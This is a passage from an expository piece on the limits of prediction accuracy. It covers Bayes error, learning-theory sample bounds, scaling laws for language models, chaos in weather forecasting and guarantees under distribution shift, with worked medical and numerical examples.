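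Even a few wrong labels matter once models are very accurate. The transformer's error of 0.05% on the animals-and-artefacts task is five images in a test set of 10,000. If three of those five labels were wrong, most of the model's apparent error would come from the test's labels. Collecting more annotations helps to find random slips, because a careless answer stands out when 49 other people disagree with it, but it doesn't help to find a mistake that everybody makes.

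A measured error below a credible estimate of the Bayes error is a reason to investigate. Test answers may have leaked into the training data, or the estimate and the test may refer to different labels, as CIFAR-10 shows.

### Estimating overlap from neighbouring cases

Most datasets have only one label per case, but researchers can treat similar cases as if they were repeated observations of the same case. In *The Art of Misclassification*, Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this kind based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They describe it as an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier, whatever its design and however much data it has.

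The method estimates the measure by counting what share of each data point's neighbours belongs to each class. It then computes a local entropy from those shares, scaled to equal the error of always guessing the most common class. With this scaling the logarithms cancel, and the local entropy is one minus the largest share. If 12 of a patient's 16 nearest neighbours are diseased, the local entropy is 0.25. The average of these values is in practice a nearest-neighbour estimate of the Bayes error, and one minus that average is the estimated limit on accuracy.

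The bound is sound if the shares are the true class probabilities at each point. Shares among neighbours only approximate those probabilities, and they depend on how far away a neighbour may be. Franco and colleagues prove that in a finite dataset with continuous measurements, shrinking the neighbourhood eventually raises the estimated limit to 100%, because each point ends up alone. Expanding it to cover the whole dataset lowers the estimate to the share of the most common class. In a dataset where 60% of patients are healthy, the choice of neighbourhood could therefore move the estimate from 60% to 100%. The share of healthy patients is enough to show that the true limit lies in that range.

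The measure has a mixed record on real data. Franco and colleagues trained four ordinary types of classifier on a range of public datasets. On most of them, the estimated limit was close to the average accuracy of the best type, but on several, classifiers exceeded that limit. One was Car Evaluation, in which six categorical attributes fully determine a car's rating. The true Bayes error is therefore zero, and a tiny decision tree can learn the rule. But the dataset has too few examples of each combination of attributes, so the method has to use neighbours with different combinations and often different ratings, and it counts these differences as overlap.

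Classifiers also exceeded the estimated limit on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals. A 1 and a 7 can be close together when compared pixel by pixel, even though a reader can easily tell them apart. The researchers tried six distance measures, and they regard choosing the right one as probably the biggest challenge for the method. They attribute the failures mainly to small samples and unsuitable distance measures. That seems right, but it means the estimate is an informed guess that better data or a better distance measure can overturn, rather than an upper bound on what a classifier can do.

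Carlos Gershenson, one of the paper's authors, draws a broader conclusion in *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (2025), a general-audience essay in The Conversation. In his main example, his group used the records of more than half a million Mexican students to predict which students would finish their degrees on time, with accuracy near 80%. As with the thousand identical records in the previous section, no classifier can be right about every student when some have the same records but different outcomes.

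The argument is valid, but the 80% figure only puts an upper bound of about 20% on the Bayes error for those records, because a better model might find something the others missed. With so many students, one could look for groups whose records match exactly and count how many students in each group had the less common outcome. This would estimate the Bayes error directly, as Ishida and colleagues do, although small groups would bias the estimate downwards.

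Gershenson's conclusion that AI errors may be impossible to eliminate is well founded for tasks like this one, where the records leave out much of what decides the outcome. It doesn't apply to every task, since zero error is possible on Car Evaluation, a task from his own group's paper.

### Life outcomes

The grade predictions behind the family interviews in the previous section came from the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge. Participants predicted six outcomes for 4,242 families when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance ("grit"), the family's eviction and material hardship, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training. They saw these outcomes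 for half of the families, and the organizers held back the rest to evaluate the predictions. In total, 160 teams made valid submissions.

The organizers scored each set of predictions with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ(*y* − ȳ)²,

where *y* is a family's actual outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. This is the scale on which the best grade predictions scored 0.19. The best score for material hardship was similar, but for the other four outcomes it was only about 0.05. An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical size of the errors, measured as a root mean square, by only 11% compared with predicting the average. An *R*² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%.

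The organizers also ran a simple statistical model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy for it at age 9. The best submissions could use 12,942 variables but predicted only somewhat better than this model, and many submissions predicted worse.

There is some evidence that these scores mark the limit of predictability. The teams used very different methods, yet for every outcome, even the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the actual results. Combining the submissions barely improved the predictions. Every team also tended to make large errors on the same families, such as those that had been evicted.

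But all the teams learned from the same families, so they could also have missed the same patterns. In their follow-up study, Lundberg and colleagues explain why learning error might be large here too. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate, and the teams had grades for just 2,121 children to train on.

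The follow-up interviews also point to irreducible error. Bella, for example, had a stable and apparently happy childhood, but after the age-9 survey her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. The interviews didn't reveal a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. The important influences were often particular to one child, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement so that a boy could pursue his interest in fitness.

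Lundberg and colleagues expect that forecasts of life outcomes from long-running surveys will usually be poor. They suggest exceptions when a few variables carry most of the information, as when someone's past result is a good guide to their next one, or when the outcome follows the data so closely, perhaps within a day, that little can happen in between. Salganik and colleagues likewise limit their result to six outcomes, one study and one group of people. The Challenge is strong evidence that good researchers with excellent survey data could not predict these outcomes well, but it doesn't show how much of the error was irreducible and how much was learning error.

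### Chaos and the weather

A long gap between measurement and outcome can make the outcome unpredictable even when nothing unforeseen intervenes and the forecaster knows the exact rule. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The process involves no chance, but a forecaster who measures the starting number with an error of 0.001 is off by 0.002 after one step, 0.004 after two, and more than 0.5 after nine, by which point the forecast is worthless.

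Systems in which small differences grow like this are chaotic. While the error is small, it grows roughly exponentially, from a starting value *d*₀ to *d*₀e^(λ*t*) after time *t*. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable maximum *D*, and solving for that moment gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(*D*/*d*₀).

Making the first measurement ten times more precise replaces *d*₀ with *d*₀/10, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. The gain is the same however precise the measurement already was. In the doubling example, it is about 3.3 steps.

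Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half. A tenfold gain in precision then buys about five extra days:

| Starting error as a share of the tolerable error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5 days |
| 1/100 | 10 days |
| 1/1,000 | 15 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 30 days |

Extending the forecast horizon from 15 days to 30 takes measurements a thousand times more precise. This formula sets no final limit, so the horizon could be any length if the starting error were small enough. In practice, the cost of more precise measurements would limit forecasters.

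The traditional estimate that detailed weather forecasts must fail after about two weeks rests on an argument that goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Errors about small features grow faster than errors about large ones. A mistake about a thundercloud grows within hours, while a mistake about a large storm system takes days. As instruments capture finer detail, the remaining errors concern smaller features and spoil the forecast faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

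In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest feature that instruments can detect extends the forecast by about 63% as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving adds a day, the second adds 0.63 days and the third adds 0.40. Infinitely many halvings would add a total of 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 days. Under these assumptions, no instrument could extend forecasts beyond a fixed horizon, even though the laws of motion are deterministic. Whether that horizon is near two weeks depends on how fast small errors grow in the actual atmosphere, which is hard to measure.

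The GraphCast experiments by Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week figure, but the model's coarse grid is another reason for caution, besides those in the previous section. Its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, too far apart to represent a single thundercloud. If the fast growth of tiny errors begins at such small scales, the model may lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. Errors could then grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the atmosphere, and its horizon could be longer than the atmosphere's. A more direct test would start forecasts from better observations, without using any later weather, and measure how many days of skill the better observations added.

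## Can more data and larger models remove the remaining error?

The rest of a model's error comes from having too narrow a family of rules to choose from or too few training examples. Larger models can reduce the first kind of error, and more data can reduce the second. We can partly predict how fast these errors shrink from learning theory, under the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

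### How many examples guarantee a low error rate

Suppose a developer has a list of a million candidate rules and knows that one of them is always right. Training means discarding every rule that gets an example wrong and then choosing any rule that survives. The danger is that a bad rule survives by luck. A rule with an error rate above ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives *n* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). If there are *M* rules on the list, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most *M* times that. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *n* gives

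*n* ≥ (ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the bound this way and call such a rule "probably approximately correct". For a million rules and a δ of 1%, ln *M* is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. An error rate of at most 1% requires 1,843 examples, and one of at most 0.01% requires 184,207.

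The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For 1% error, a list of a trillion rules requires 3,224 examples, less than twice as many as a list of a million. The textbook suggests using every program of up to a billion bits, which is still a finite list and, by the same formula, requires about 69 billion examples. The number of examples grows faster as the error shrinks, since each tenfold cut in ε requires ten times as many, and no finite number gives an ε of zero.

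The bound also relies on the list containing a perfect rule. If it might not, the developer has to compare rules by their training error, which is partly luck. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the number of examples that bring every rule's training error within ε of its true error rate, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

*n* ≥ (ln 2*M* + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For the same million rules, a margin of one percentage point takes about 95,600 examples, and a margin of 0.01 points takes about 956 million.

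Most real classifiers have continuous parameters, so the list of candidate rules is infinite and ln *M* is useless. The VC dimension replaces it. This is the largest number of inputs to which a set of rules can give every possible combination of labels. For example, rules that call a patient diseased when a blood value is above some cut-off can label any one patient either way, but they can't call the lower of two patients diseased and the higher one healthy, so their VC dimension is 1. If some rule in the set is perfect, the lowest worst-case error that any learning method can guarantee is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the number of training examples, *n*.

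For neural networks, this guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. Zhao shows that the VC dimension of a simple kind of network with *p* parameters is at most proportional to *p* log *p*. Many modern networks have far more parameters than training examples and can fit even random labels, yet they do well on new cases from real data. Zhao's explanation is that worst-case counting does not account for the structure of the data or the particular solution that training finds. In practice, a held-out test is much better evidence of how such a network will perform on new cases than its VC dimension.

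### No free lunch

These bounds all start from a set of rules that someone chose before seeing the data. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are about what happens without such a choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oats. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A program has seen six kinds, none of them tasty, and must predict the other two. There are four possibilities for the truth:

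| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Mistakes if the program predicts "not tasty" for both | Mistakes if it predicts "not tasty" and then "tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all labellings are equally likely, continuing the pattern in an incomplete set of examples does no better on average than breaking it. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average under this assumption.

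The conclusion depends on treating all labellings as equally likely. If they are, the label of an unseen bowl is a coin toss, and the earlier bowls don't help predict it. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, some critics replied that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible ones. Wolpert agreed that this is why some algorithms work better in practice, but he wanted a formal justification for favouring any of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he had the burden of proof the wrong way round, because he never justified weighting all labellings equally.

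For any program that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some problem on which it does badly and another program does well. Standard methods aren't meant to do well on every problem from data alone, because they also take a set of candidate rules as input. They can then be justified relative to that set, just as the sample bounds hold relative to it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that no set of rules has an absolute justification. So a claim of zero error on unseen inputs always rests partly on an assumption about the rule, although that assumption may be very well supported.

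### Three speeds of learning

The worst-case bounds allow the distribution to change with the sample size, so that each size is paired with the hardest distribution for it. A hospital has only one distribution and wants to know how its error will fall as it collects more scans. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) consider any set of at least three rules that includes rules with error rates as close to zero as one likes. They prove that the best achievable rate at which error falls is always exponential, proportional to 1/*n*, or arbitrarily slow.

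When the list of rules is finite, the chance that an imperfect rule fits every example falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Suppose the best imperfect rule on the million-rule list has an error rate of 1%. The chance that any imperfect rule fits every one of 3,000 examples is then below one in ten million, so the developer almost certainly ends up with a rule that makes no mistakes. But the developer doesn't know this error rate. If the best imperfect rule were wrong only once in a billion cases, eliminating it would take billions of examples.

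When the cut-off between healthy and diseased values can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, the average error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. The examples show only that the cut-off lies somewhere between the highest healthy value and the lowest diseased one, a gap that narrows with more examples but never closes. If the values are spread evenly, choosing the midpoint of the gap leaves an average error rate of about 1/(2*n*), or 0.05% after 1,000 examples.

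If the correct rule could be any possible rule, learning can be arbitrarily slow. Some learning methods approach zero error on every distribution, but for any method and any timetable for reducing error, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method keeps falling behind the timetable. This means nobody could tell a hospital how many scans it would need to reach a given error rate.

A game determines which speed applies. One player names an input and the other gives it either label, and they continue as long as some rule in the set fits all the labels so far. Learning can be exponentially fast unless the first player can keep the game going forever by always finding another input for which both labels are still possible. With a continuous cut-off, the first player can do this by naming the middle of the remaining gap each time. If the cut-off must be a positive whole number, such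 as a count of symptoms, the second player can label the first input "diseased", which leaves finitely many cut-offs, so the game must end. Learning is therefore exponentially fast even though there are infinitely many possible cut-offs. When learning cannot be exponential, a harder version of the game, with larger and larger batches of inputs, determines whether the speed is 1/*n* or arbitrarily slow.

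Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop the assumption of a near-perfect rule, so the labels may be noisy. They show that as the number of training examples, *n*, grows, a learner's error can approach that of the best rule in the set at four possible speeds. The speed is exponential if the set is finite. If the set is infinite, the speed is almost exponential, slightly faster than 1/√*n*, or arbitrarily slow. More data narrows only the gap to the best rule and does not lower the irreducible error.

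### Scaling laws and their constant

Because theory gives so little guidance on large networks, developers measure how they improve. Most of this work concerns language models, networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. In January 2020, as the London Review of Books recounts, researchers at OpenAI reported that such models improved smoothly with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Regularities of this kind are known as scaling laws. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, write the usual form with a constant term, which for data is

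loss = *L*∞ + (*D*₀/*D*)^α.

Here *D* is the amount of training data, and *L*∞, *D*₀ and α are numbers fitted to the measurements. The second term shrinks as data are added, and the constant *L*∞ remains.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, interprets the constant as the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. This uncertainty is not an error rate, because it can be positive even when every answer the model gives is correct. Suppose half of all programmers who add up a column of figures call the result "total" and the other half call it "sum". No model can predict the name better than a coin toss, so its log loss at that word averages at least 0.69, yet both programs work. A fitted constant can also include reducible error. If researchers add data but keep the size of the model fixed, *L*∞ includes the loss from whatever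 a model of that size can't learn.

Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling to separate tasks by how reliable a model could be. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves. If there are eight equally likely answers and the input narrows them to two, it resolves two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 2/3. For arithmetic and formal proofs, the ceiling is 1 as long as all correct outputs count as the same. For creative writing it is lower, because the right output depends partly on the reader's taste. A ceiling of 1 allows perfect reliability but doesn't show that any model achieves it.

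Cutting the reducible term to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times as much data, where α is the scaling exponent. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) reports that published exponents are about 1/3 when researchers fit a constant and 0.05 to 0.10 when they leave it out.

| Exponent | Data needed to halve the term | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
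|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

The two sets of exponents differ so much because one describes the total loss and the other describes only the reducible part. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is constant and 0.3 is reducible, and the exponent for the reducible part is 1/3. With 1,000 times as much data, the reducible part falls to 0.03 and the total to 1.73. Fitting a power law without a constant to those two totals would give an exponent of only 0.02, even though the reducible part has fallen by 90%.

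### Can scaling reach scientific reliability?

Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that more data and larger models can't remove the remaining error. Error falls as a small power of the resources used. They take the exponent to be 0.1, which is generous, since OpenAI's 2020 figures were 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing. At 0.1, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten billion times the resources, and at 0.05 it takes 10²⁰ times the computing. Scientists who estimate a quantity by averaging random samples need only 100 times as many samples for the same gain, and they already consider that a lot. Coveney and Succi suggest that the exponents are low because the processing that lets a network learn complicated patterns also produces occasional very large deviations, which take a lot of data to average away. They present this mechanism as plausible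 but don't claim to have measured it.

Their arithmetic is right, but they treat the loss as an error that should reach zero. They admit that loss and error aren't equivalent, and that mispredicting a word often does no harm. Their exponents also come from fits without a constant. When critics raised this, Succi and colleagues replied that even a small constant soon dominates the total loss, which then falls very slowly however fast the reducible part shrinks. That is true, as the example above shows, but a total loss levelling off at its minimum isn't evidence that the avoidable errors are hard to remove.

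Succi and colleagues also make a geometric argument. If the data vary in *d* independent directions, dividing that space into cells of width *s* takes about *s*^(−*d*) cells. Approximating a smooth function by a flat piece in each cell leaves a squared error proportional to *s*⁴, so with *N* cells the error is proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*). They put *d* at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. But they also describe 4/*d* as a lower bound on the exponent, and a lower bound can't show that the exponent is small. If the true exponent is 1/3, the formula gives *d* = 12.

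Even with the critics' exponent of 1/3, near-perfect reliability would be hard to reach by adding data. Cutting the reducible loss to a thousandth of its current value would take a billion times as much data, and few fields have nearly that much available.

Some newer measurements partly support Coveney and Succi. Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of several datasets and estimated epistemic uncertainty from how much different versions of a classifier disagreed. Disagreement mostly fell as a power of the amount of data, but it was usually still too large to ignore when they used all the data, and it rose in some runs that combined two particular training techniques. The support is only partial because disagreement doesn't capture errors that all the versions share.

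One piece of evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 ways of estimating uncertainty on language models answering trivia, school mathematics and programming questions. Estimated uncertainty was lower for larger models, but a large model could simply be more confident in its mistakes. Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks is more direct. On the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models' scores have converged, the top scores are all close to perfect, whereas most writing benchmarks level off well below the maximum. If low exponents alone kept models unreliable, mathematics scores should also have levelled off well short of perfect. Coveney and Succi also exclude models that reason at length before answering, so their argument doesn't directly apply to a system such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

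Science may not need errors to be so rare. Scientists routinely use uncertain predictions, provided they know how large the uncertainty is. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a method by Coveney and Wouter Edeling for estimating how uncertainty in a trained network's parameters affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's false statements. If it did, users would know better which answers to distrust, but the chatbot would be wrong just as often.

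### Networks that make no mistakes

An error rate can reach zero, unlike a quantity that follows a power law towards zero. For example, a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every input makes no mistakes, although its log loss is still above zero.

Small networks can reach zero error on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, then 100 + 20 comes to 7, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. A developer can train a network on 30% of them, or 3,831 pairs, and then test it on all 12,769 within seconds. Such networks often memorize their training pairs first and start to get the others right only much later, a delay called grokking. If the finished network gets every pair right, its error rate is exactly zero, no matter how often each pair comes up. This result has no margin of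 error because the test covers every possible pair.

One method that a network could use treats each number as an angle on the dial. It adds the angles for *a* and *b*, and then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores at most 0.998, so the correct answer always has the highest score. Small errors in the scores don't change the answer as long as they don't close that gap, and a network can widen the gap by combining the scores for several well-chosen multiples of the angle. The network can therefore answer correctly even though training never finds the exact parameters.

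The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to the 8,938 pairs that the network hasn't seen. If the developer had filled the addition table with random numbers, the same network would get only about one in 113 unseen pairs right. The network succeeds on modular addition because a short rule covers the whole table, the network can represent that rule, and training tends to find it.

Checking the result also requires that the two numbers determine the answer, so that the Bayes error is zero, and that there are few enough inputs to try them all. Someone must also be able to work out each correct answer without relying on the network. The Car Evaluation task meets the same conditions, but chest scans meet almost none of them.

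Even addition soon has too many possible inputs to check this way. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 10²³ years. Tests of a network that adds such numbers can cover only a tiny sample of the pairs, so we would need a mathematical proof about the network itself to be certain that it always adds correctly. Because the correct sums never change, a proof or a complete check would stay valid as long as nobody altered the network.

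## What can be guaranteed when use differs from training?

The correct answer to a sum is fixed, but a hospital's patients can change after a system is trained, and so can what their test results indicate. When this happens, the sample bounds in the previous section no longer apply, and a rule that is nearly perfect on the training distribution can be wrong on every new case.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

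In the earlier example, a clinic takes one blood measurement from each patient. Half the patients are healthy, with values on a bell curve centred on 0, and half are diseased, with values on a bell curve centred on 2. The best rule flags values above 1 and is wrong for 15.9% of patients. Three other clinics then adopt this rule without retraining it.

A referral clinic sees only unclear cases, with values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A given value still carries the same probability of disease as before. This is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The cut-off at 1 is still the best possible rule, but its error rate rises to 38% because every patient's value is fairly close to the cut-off.

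A screening clinic tests the general public, of whom 10% are diseased. Healthy and diseased people's values follow the same two curves as before, and only the sizes of the groups differ. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) call this target shift in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, and many others call it label shift. The old cut-off is wrong exactly as often as before, but only 37% of the patients it flags are diseased, compared with 84% at the original clinic. Raising the cut-off to 2.1 would reduce the error rate to 7.0%, but it would also miss more than half of the diseased people.

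The last clinic's laboratory uses a new chemical that adds 1 to every reading, so a reading of 1.5, which used to suggest disease, now suggests health. This change in the relation between input and label is called concept shift. The old cut-off flags half of the healthy patients, and the error rate is 26.1% until somebody moves the cut-off to 2.

| Shift | What changes | Error of the old cut-off | Lowest possible error |
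|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Covariate shift | How common each value is | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Label shift | The share of diseased patients | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| Concept shift | What a value means | 26.1% | 15.9% |

Real shifts often combine these. The new chemical, for instance, also changes how common each reading is.

### A bound on the error in use

The best-known guarantee for such cases comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target, so a rule's source error is its error rate on the training distribution and its target error is its error rate in use. For every rule in the set that the developers chose,

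target error ≤ source error + *D* + λ.

*D* measures the distance between the source and target distributions. Any two rules in the set disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases, and *D* is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. λ measures how well a single rule can do on both distributions. The shared rule is the rule in the set with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and λ is that sum.

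The proof compares the rule with the shared rule. On target cases, the rule can be wrong only where the shared rule is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher on target cases than on source cases. On source cases, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The rule's target error is therefore at most its source error plus *D* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the shared rule's source and target errors.

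At the clinic with the new chemical, the source error is 15.9%, *D* is 24.2% and λ is 37.5%, so the upper bound on the target error is 77.6%. The bound is correct, since the actual target error is 26.1%, but it is too loose for a clinic to use.

Developers can estimate the source error from a held-out test. To estimate *D* they need inputs from both places but no labels. They train a second classifier to tell which place each input came from. If the best such classifier mistakes 40% of the old inputs for new ones and 40% of the new ones for old, *D* is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it never makes a mistake, *D* is 1. (Strictly, this classifier has to mark the cases on which two rules from the set disagree. For cut-offs, that means all values within some interval.)

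This estimate needs a lot of data. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place, the guarantee still adds about 19 percentage points for sampling error at 95% confidence, even for a set as simple as cut-offs, which has a VC dimension of 1.

λ, however, depends on the correct labels in the new setting and generally can't be estimated without them, as Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. λ also makes the bound loose when labels are noisy. If nothing changes between training and use, *D* is zero, but λ is still twice the clinic's 15.9% error, so the bound is 47.6%, three times the true error. Stavropoulos shows how to train a predictor for which the source error drops out of the bound, which would reduce it to 31.7%. The remaining 31.7% is λ, which no method can avoid in the worst case.

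### Why no method can do without assumptions

Suppose the adults-only hospital from the first section begins to admit children, who soon make up 5% of its patients. Imagine two possible worlds. Each adult scan has the same correct label in both. In the first world, disease looks the same in children as in adults. In the second, every child's scan has the opposite of the label it has in the first. The training scans all come from adults, so they are identical in both worlds, and unlabelled scans of children would be identical too. The training procedure therefore produces the same program in both worlds.

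Any label this program gives a child's scan is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Its error rates on children in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world it mislabels at least half the children, which is at least 2.5% of all patients. In general, if a share *p* of the cases in use falls where there was no training data, the error rate is at least *p*/2 in some possible world. A larger network or a million more adult scans wouldn't lower this bound.

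A program could keep its expected loss to 2.5% in every possible world by tossing a coin for each child. A program that always gives the same answer to the same scan risks losing the full 5%, because in some possible world all its answers about children are wrong.

Some labels do flip between training and use, though a world in which every label flips is far-fetched. For example, an infant's thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, is often large enough to widen the central shadow on a chest scan, whereas a similar shadow in an adult could suggest a tumour.

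Even if the true rule is simple, the training data may not determine the correct predictions for new patients. Suppose the developers know that covariate shift holds and that some cut-off is perfect for both the training patients and the new ones, so that λ is zero. All the training patients have values below 1 and are healthy, and all the new patients have values near 3. Cut-offs of 2 and 4 fit the training data equally well, but the new patients are all diseased if the true cut-off is 2 and all healthy if it is 4.

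*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version of this that applies to cut-offs and to many richer sets of rules. For any learning method, and any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, some way of labelling the inputs satisfies both assumptions but makes the method fail. With probability at least one half, its target error is one half or more, which is no better than guessing.

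They prove the same for covariate shift combined with a small distance *D*. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with interleaved points, and their example can be adapted to a medical test. Suppose the test gives whole-number readings from 1 to 100. The training patients are all healthy and have odd readings, while the new patients are all diseased and have even readings. Both groups are evenly spread over their readings. Each reading has only one correct label, so covariate shift holds. Two cut-offs disagree on a range of neighbouring readings, which contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even ones, so *D* is only 2%. A cut-off above 100 classifies everyone as healthy, which is right for every training patient and wrong for every new one. The best shared cut-off does hardly better, and λ is 98%. The Ben-David bound here is 0 + 2% + 98% = 100%, and the target error is also 100%.

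These results also affect reweighting, a common remedy for covariate shift in which developers give more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose training values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and patients are healthy up to 70, diseased from 70 to 90, and healthy again above 90. If the developers can use only one cut-off and must flag everything above it, the best choice is 70, with an error rate of 10%. Now a new clinic sees only patients with values above 90. If the relation between values and disease is unchanged, all these patients are healthy. The old rule is wrong about every one of them, and reweighting removes all the errors by moving the cut-off to 100. But if such values indicate disease at the new clinic, the old rule makes no errors, and reweighting makes it wrong about every patient. The training data and the unlabelled readings are the same in both cases,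 so the developers need other information to decide whether to reweight.

### What makes a guarantee possible

The argument with the two worlds fails if training covered every kind of case that occurs in use. Suppose each input is at least *C* times as common in training as in use, and the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Then

target error ≤ source error / *C*,

because no mistake can become more than 1/*C* times as frequent. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives this bound. If *C* is 1/20, a source error of 0.01% becomes at most 0.2%. A source error of exactly zero stays zero however small *C* is, as long as it is above zero. So a rule that makes no mistakes on its training distribution can survive a shift intact. The bound is no help to the blood clinic, since 20 times 15.9% is more than 100%.

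Overlap can also be hard to exploit. Imagine black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰. Half have one label and half the other, in no discernible pattern. The training images are drawn evenly from all of them, but the new images come from only one half, so they all have the same label. One labelled new image would reveal it. Without one, the developers have to find an image that appears both in the training set and among the new images. A theorem from Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, included in the survey by Redko and colleagues, implies that for an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence, the developers would need at least 870 trillion images, training and new images combined.

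Labels on real images follow patterns, and assumptions about those patterns reduce the need for data. One such assumption is that the boundaries between classes mostly run through sparsely populated regions, so that similar cases usually share a label. A program can then give each new patient the label of the most similar training patient. The training data must cover the same regions as the new patients but needn't include exact matches. Ben-David's guarantee limits this method's target error to at most twice the lowest possible, plus a term for how often the assumption fails and another that shrinks as training data accumulate. That last term shrinks very slowly when each patient has many measurements. With nine per patient, halving it takes 1,024 times as many training patients.

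Knowing what caused a shift can be more useful than having more data. If the laboratory knows that the new chemical adds a constant to every reading and that nothing else has changed, it can repair the rule using only unlabelled readings. The average reading has risen from 1 to 2, so subtracting 1 restores the old error rate of 15.9%. But the average would also be 2 if the chemical had no effect and every patient were now diseased. In that case, subtracting 1 would raise the share of patients the rule misses from 15.9% to 50%. Unlabelled readings are also enough to measure label shift if the two curves stay the same. The average reading is then twice the share of diseased patients, so an average of 0.2 at the screening clinic means that 10% are diseased.

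The same reasoning favours inputs that are causally connected to the disease. The texture of a tumour probably indicates the same thing in most hospitals. A mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of each image may correlate with disease in the training data, perhaps because that hospital treats the sickest patients, but be uninformative elsewhere. A model that does not use the mark may score worse in training but better in use.

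The most direct remedy is to label some cases from the new setting. The clinic can use a random sample of 1,000 labelled patients to estimate the target error without any of these bounds, and can also retrain on that sample. Ben-David and colleagues calculate how to weight old and new examples. Once the number of new labels exceeds roughly the VC dimension divided by (*D* + λ)², it is better to leave out the old data. With a VC dimension of 10 and a *D* + λ of 0.1, that happens at about 1,000 new labels.

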